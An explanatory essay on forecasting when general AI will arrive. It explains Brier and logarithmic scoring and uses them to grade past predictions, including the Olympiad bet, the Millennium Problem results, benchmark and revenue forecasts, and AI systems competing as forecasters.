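Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the research organization Convergent Research, points out that even if scaling doesn't solve continual learning directly, a scaled-up model "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher." He doubts this will happen soon, because he thinks moving beyond their own paradigm will be too hard for language models. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger version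 of Marblestone's doubt, in which current designs can neither become AGI nor invent the design that would. They also caution that automating more of the work might not speed up progress, since developers may need the automation just to maintain the current pace.

AI systems that do research will be most capable if language models keep improving, but then language models may reach AGI themselves. A forecaster therefore can't simply add probability to untried designs because AI systems could help develop them. That help makes the most difference if language models become good enough to do research and then stop improving. The table gives an example with invented numbers for AGI by 2040.

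| Current methods | Probability | Chance that an alternative works | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach AGI | 50% | Not needed | 0 points |
| Automate much of AI research, then stall | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| Stall before that | 20% | 10% | 2 points |

Alternatives raise this forecaster's total from 50% to 64%. If automated researchers did not help find a new design, the 40% would fall to 10%, and alternatives would add only 5 points.

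## How the estimates have fared against events

Nobody can grade most forecasts of general AI yet, because their dates are still in the future. But forecasters have also predicted benchmark scores, company revenues, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solutions to famous open problems. Many of these predictions came due in 2025 and 2026, and the ones about AI capabilities were mostly too cautious, especially in mathematics.

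### Scoring rules and calibration

If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 30% did worse than one who gave it 81%, though she wasn't simply wrong. A scoring rule measures the difference. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. On the logarithmic score, someone who always says 50% scores one bit per question, and each halving of q adds another bit.

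| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Bits if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Bits if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.86 | 3.8 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 1.7 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 81% | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 2.4 |

Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by saying what they believe. If someone believes an event has a 30% chance and says so, her expected loss is 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.88 bits. Saying 7% would raise it to 1.22 bits, and saying 81% to 1.77. Grading people by the plain gap between forecast and outcome wouldn't reward honesty. If she forecast a probability p, her expected gap would be 0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.7 × p = 0.3 + 0.4p, so she would do best to say 0%.

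The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most in how they treat certainty. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that the probability of AI exceeding the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 was "~100%". If he is wrong, his Brier score will be about 1, the worst possible. His penalty under the logarithmic rule would be about 10 bits if "~100%" is read as 99.9%, and infinite if it is read as exactly 100%.

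The difference between two forecasters' scores in bits also measures how much an event should change our relative trust in them. If an event happens that one gave 81% and the other 30%, the likelihood ratio is 81/30 = 2.7, which is the 1.4-bit difference in their scores. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour the first by 73% to 27%, but a single event rarely settles who is better.

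A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and checking this takes many events. Even with 100 independent events at 20%, anywhere from 12 to 28 could happen without giving much reason to doubt her. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a forecast is useful. Someone who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

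Nobody has a record like this for general AI, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The annual State of AI Report does grade its own predictions, and it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025. But it gave no probabilities, so its 48% hit rate could be poor or excellent, depending on how likely the predicted events seemed at the time. The misses are more informative, because many got the timing wrong. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this took longer.

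### Predictions of human-level AI since 1950

Older predictions of human-level AI usually gave a year without a probability. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 of them, going back to 1950. More than a third predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. There was also little difference between predictions that had already failed and those whose dates had not yet passed.

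If people in 1960, 1980 and 2000 all expected human-level AI in about twenty years, their predictions are poor evidence of how far the field had come. AI could still have been close in 2012, because someone who predicts "twenty years" every year may eventually be right. The collection of predictions is probably also skewed toward optimists, since people who expect something to take centuries seldom publish a date for it.

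Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. Computers helped prove the four colour theorem in 1976, but people devised the argument. The prediction was early by about a decade or by more than half a century, depending on how much human help is allowed.

Later forecasters have made errors in both directions. Open Philanthropy's analysis of a Metaculus prize tournament on AI progress found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in measures of research output and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. Raising every AI forecast by some fixed amount would therefore be wrong.

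### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six very hard problems for high school students. Around the start of 2022, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used it to test a disagreement about how AI would progress. Christiano expected fairly smooth improvement, while Yudkowsky thought sudden leaps more likely. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

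In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Both Christiano and Yudkowsky had thought this unlikely. Christiano's penalty was 3.6 bits and Yudkowsky's was at most 2.6. Yudkowsky did better, and people often describe the exchange as a bet that he won. But if he meant 16%, the likelihood ratio between them is only 2, so someone who had found them equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one.

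In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts were about as doubtful as Christiano that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters were much more doubtful. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Under logarithmic scoring, those forecasts receive penalties of 5.4 and 3.5 bits. Both groups also underestimated language models' scores on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

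The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics that had come due by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but superforecasters still made large errors about AI.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to a second, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The same day, Alpöge,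 working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean, and independent mathematicians had verified it with several checkers by the next day.

Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this rank. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025 gave median probabilities of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as late as the summer of 2026, leading forecasters put the chance of it happening that year at 5%.

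The table scores each forecast as if it had simply been about AI solving such a problem or contributing substantially to a solution.

| Forecast | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter of LEAP experts, by 2040 | 81% or more | 0.3 or less |
| Median LEAP expert, by 2040 | 60% | 0.7 |
| Bottom quarter of LEAP experts, by 2040 | 30% or less | 1.7 or more |
| Median LEAP expert, by 2030 | 20% | 2.3 |
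| Todd, by the end of 2027 | 7% | 3.8 |
| Leading forecasters in summer 2026, by the end of the year | 5% | 4.3 |

These losses can't be used to rank the forecasters, because a forecast with a later deadline has an easier target. The median expert, for example, loses 0.7 bits with one answer and 2.3 with another. Todd's 7% is close to the median expert's 10% for 2027. Comparing the experts with each other is fairer, because they answered the same question about 2040, and that comparison favours the top quarter over the bottom quarter by at least 2.7 to 1.

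The 2054 date can't be scored directly, because a median doesn't show how much probability someone gave to the next two years. Suppose a researcher expected the same chance of a solution each year, with a median wait of 30 years. The chance of a solution within two years would be 1 − 2^(−2/30), or about 4.5%, and the solution would carry a penalty of 4.5 bits.

Some of the low numbers also reflect how the question is resolved. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, discovered that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication. A solution therefore had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, so Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

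A proof from the autumn of 2026 can't meet the 2027 deadline. If Todd was answering LEAP's question, the penalty for his 7% will probably be just 0.1 bits instead of 3.8. Todd nevertheless calls his estimate "woefully off", and he is right about the difficulty question. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that demand a new insight.

Other questions about the same problems had different rules. Around the end of 2024, the crowd forecast on Metaculus was 40% for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* and 58% for *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* The probability that AI solves the next one before 2028 could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 40%, or about 23% if the two answers are independent. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and publication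 in a peer-reviewed journal, so the Riemann proof might not count, because Alpöge worked with Claude. The median forecast from that question's 17 forecasters was December 2035.

LEAP forecasters who gave low estimates often cited the fact that only one of these problems had been solved in 25 years, or said that solving them needed conceptual breakthroughs beyond the current kind of AI. A mathematician among them objected that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and yield to known techniques. Forecasters who gave high estimates answered that proofs are easy to check, which makes mathematics unusually suitable for training AI. That argument has held up much better, but it also means that the proofs are limited evidence about how AI will do at work that is harder to check.

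Mayland also thought he was more likely to be underestimating AI progress than overestimating it. By Carlsmith's argument about predictable updates, this gave Mayland a reason to raise his numbers immediately, unless he expected an overestimate, though less likely, to be the larger error.

### Todd's review of recent forecasts

In October 2026, Todd scored about 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

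His own forecasts, most of them from August 2025, predicted faster progress than the typical panelist's. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd did better at forecasting METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate. Most forecasters expected a horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that in April. Todd's forecast of six hours still looked about right in October.

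Besides forecasting a pace between the slow trend and the fast one, he had misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If each step doubles the score, the same amount of progress that takes a model from 2% to 4% will later take it from 10% to 20%, rather than to the 12% he would get by adding two points again. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate.

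Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. Todd's prediction of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

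*AI 2027* has been one of the most accurate forecasts, although many readers considered it extreme. Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places 24 months after its publication in April 2025 would take 27 to 34 months, arriving between the summer of 2027 and early 2028. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, which gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario described the course of events Kokotajlo's team considered most likely, but their median dates were later, so a slightly slower pace doesn't count against them.

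In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) goes through Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, a 2021 essay, with him. The essay, written before ChatGPT existed, described models that write notes to themselves before answering, AI agents that work together, and an age of AI assistants beginning in 2026. Kokotajlo wrongly expected a flood of AI propaganda to split the internet into political camps, and he expected companies to build chip factories faster than they did. He says he was lucky to get some of the exact years right.

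His record is a good reason to take his forecasts more seriously, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Many people published scenarios about AI in the past decade, and interviewers seek out the ones whose scenarios came true.

### Forecasts for 2025 that came close

One large group of forecasters did well in its predictions for the end of 2025. Around the beginning of that year, the AI Digest surveyed 421 people, mostly followers of its newsletter and social media account. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

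| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
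| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, but they were much too low for Cybench, less so for OSWorld, and slightly too high for SWE-bench Verified. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast. The survey had given an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion.

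Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI needs qualifying, because the AI Digest's respondents correctly expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. More than half a year later, Todd and most of the LEAP panel expected a lower score than that for the end of 2026. The AI Digest's respondents were enthusiasts who followed AI closely, and they were forecasting only one year ahead. It is unknown how well they would have forecast 2026, when the score more than doubled.

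Survey respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous behaviour, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts had log losses of 0.74, 0.62 and 1.74 bits, a total of 3.1, which is slightly worse than the 3 bits from forecasting 50% each time. The first two forecasts were better than 50%, but not by enough to offset the third, which was further from 50% in the wrong direction.

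### Predictions from companies

Todd's favourable verdict on company leaders depends on which predictions one counts. In the same December 2024 post, Musk wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. AI did not do so by any demanding definition. But nobody can score the prediction, because "increasingly likely" could also describe a rise from 1% to 2%.

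Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested in January 2025 that AI agents might join the workforce that year. Programmers did start using coding agents widely, but replacing staff has proved harder. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links Altman's claim to a report that Meta gave up a plan to shrink some teams by 60% and rely more on agents. It also revisits a well-known 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google. Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. AI has since changed radiologists' work but hasn't replaced them.

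Hinton was mainly predicting how well computers would read scans, and reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Company leaders' forecasts have generally been more accurate about what a model can do in a test than about what happens in a workplace.

Todd suggests correcting these forecasts by assuming that what a leader says will happen in six months will take 6 to 18 months. Applying the same multiplier of one to three to Hassabis's October forecast of AGI in two to three years would give two to nine years. But Todd derived the rule from short-range predictions, and no one has tested it on a forecast this long.

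### How much a fast period can prove

A forecaster who gave each of ten milestones a 20% chance and then saw all ten happen may not be badly miscalibrated, because the milestones may all have depended on whether reinforcement learning would keep improving the models. If she gave that a 20% chance, and expected all ten milestones if it happened and none if it didn't, the chance of all ten was one in five. Her total penalty under logarithmic scoring would then be 2.3 bits. If the milestones were independent, the chance of all ten was about one in ten million, and the penalty would be ten times as large.

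Statisticians have a formula for less extreme cases. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n outcomes are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones when estimating an average. With ρ = 0.5, 20 forecasts are worth about 1.9, and even a thousand are worth only 2. FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium problems all test mathematics, and the same few companies train the models that do well on them. So the long list of underestimates in 2025 and 2026 is much weaker evidence about forecasters than its length suggests.

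A period of fast progress also makes habitual optimists look skilled. Someone who gives 90% to every prediction of rapid progress loses only 0.15 bits each time one comes true. The same person would have lost 3.3 bits on each prediction that self-driving cars would arrive by 2020. To tell skill from habitual optimism, we would need forecasts by the same people from both fast and slow periods, or at least cases where they correctly expected AI to be slow at something. The accurate forecasts about GDP and employment are such cases, but there are few of them.

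The link between benchmarks and general AI is weaker still. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later. This can happen, Epoch AI explains, because two people may expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, while Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median of around 2031. A major difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, which another record on FrontierMath can't settle.

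The mathematical results count strongly against the belief that the current kind of AI could never find the ideas needed for the hardest open problems. Anyone who expected AGI late for this reason has to find another reason or give up that expectation. The results do much less to weaken forecasts of late AGI that rest on the difficulty of physical work or of learning from little data.

### AI systems as forecasters

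People can now also ask an AI for a forecast. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test with questions about future events. The top system came from the company Cassi AI. The institute had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

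Metaculus avoids this problem by comparing AI systems and professional forecasters on the same new questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports the gap in logarithmic score as points, where negative numbers mean the professionals did better.

| Period | Ten best AI systems against ten professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
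| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI. Results from other contests are similar. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind when AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup.

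Critics doubt that these contests test the right skill. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench includes questions such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which a forecaster can approach with sports statistics. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. An AI can also do well by copying the price in a prediction market. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the market price they had seen, and that none had demonstrably beaten it.

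The best available market prices and expert forecasts on general AI have been too low, and AI forecasters have copied the error. Alexander includes them among the leading forecasters who gave a 5% chance to a Millennium Problem solution in the summer of 2026. He calls AI progress an "anomaly" in a field where the usual techniques otherwise work well. An AI's agreement with human experts about AGI adds little evidence, since the AI has read what they wrote.

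A government that wants to know how a new rule would change the date of AGI needs a conditional forecast, an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that researchers expect the systems to improve gradually but think they are still behind the best superforecasters.

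Such forecasts are hard to check because only one of the two policies ever takes effect. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times with one decision changed, then compare the forecast with how often each outcome follows. Doing well would show that an AI can reason about causes in a world with known rules, but it would be weaker evidence that the AI can forecast the arrival of a technology that has no precedent.
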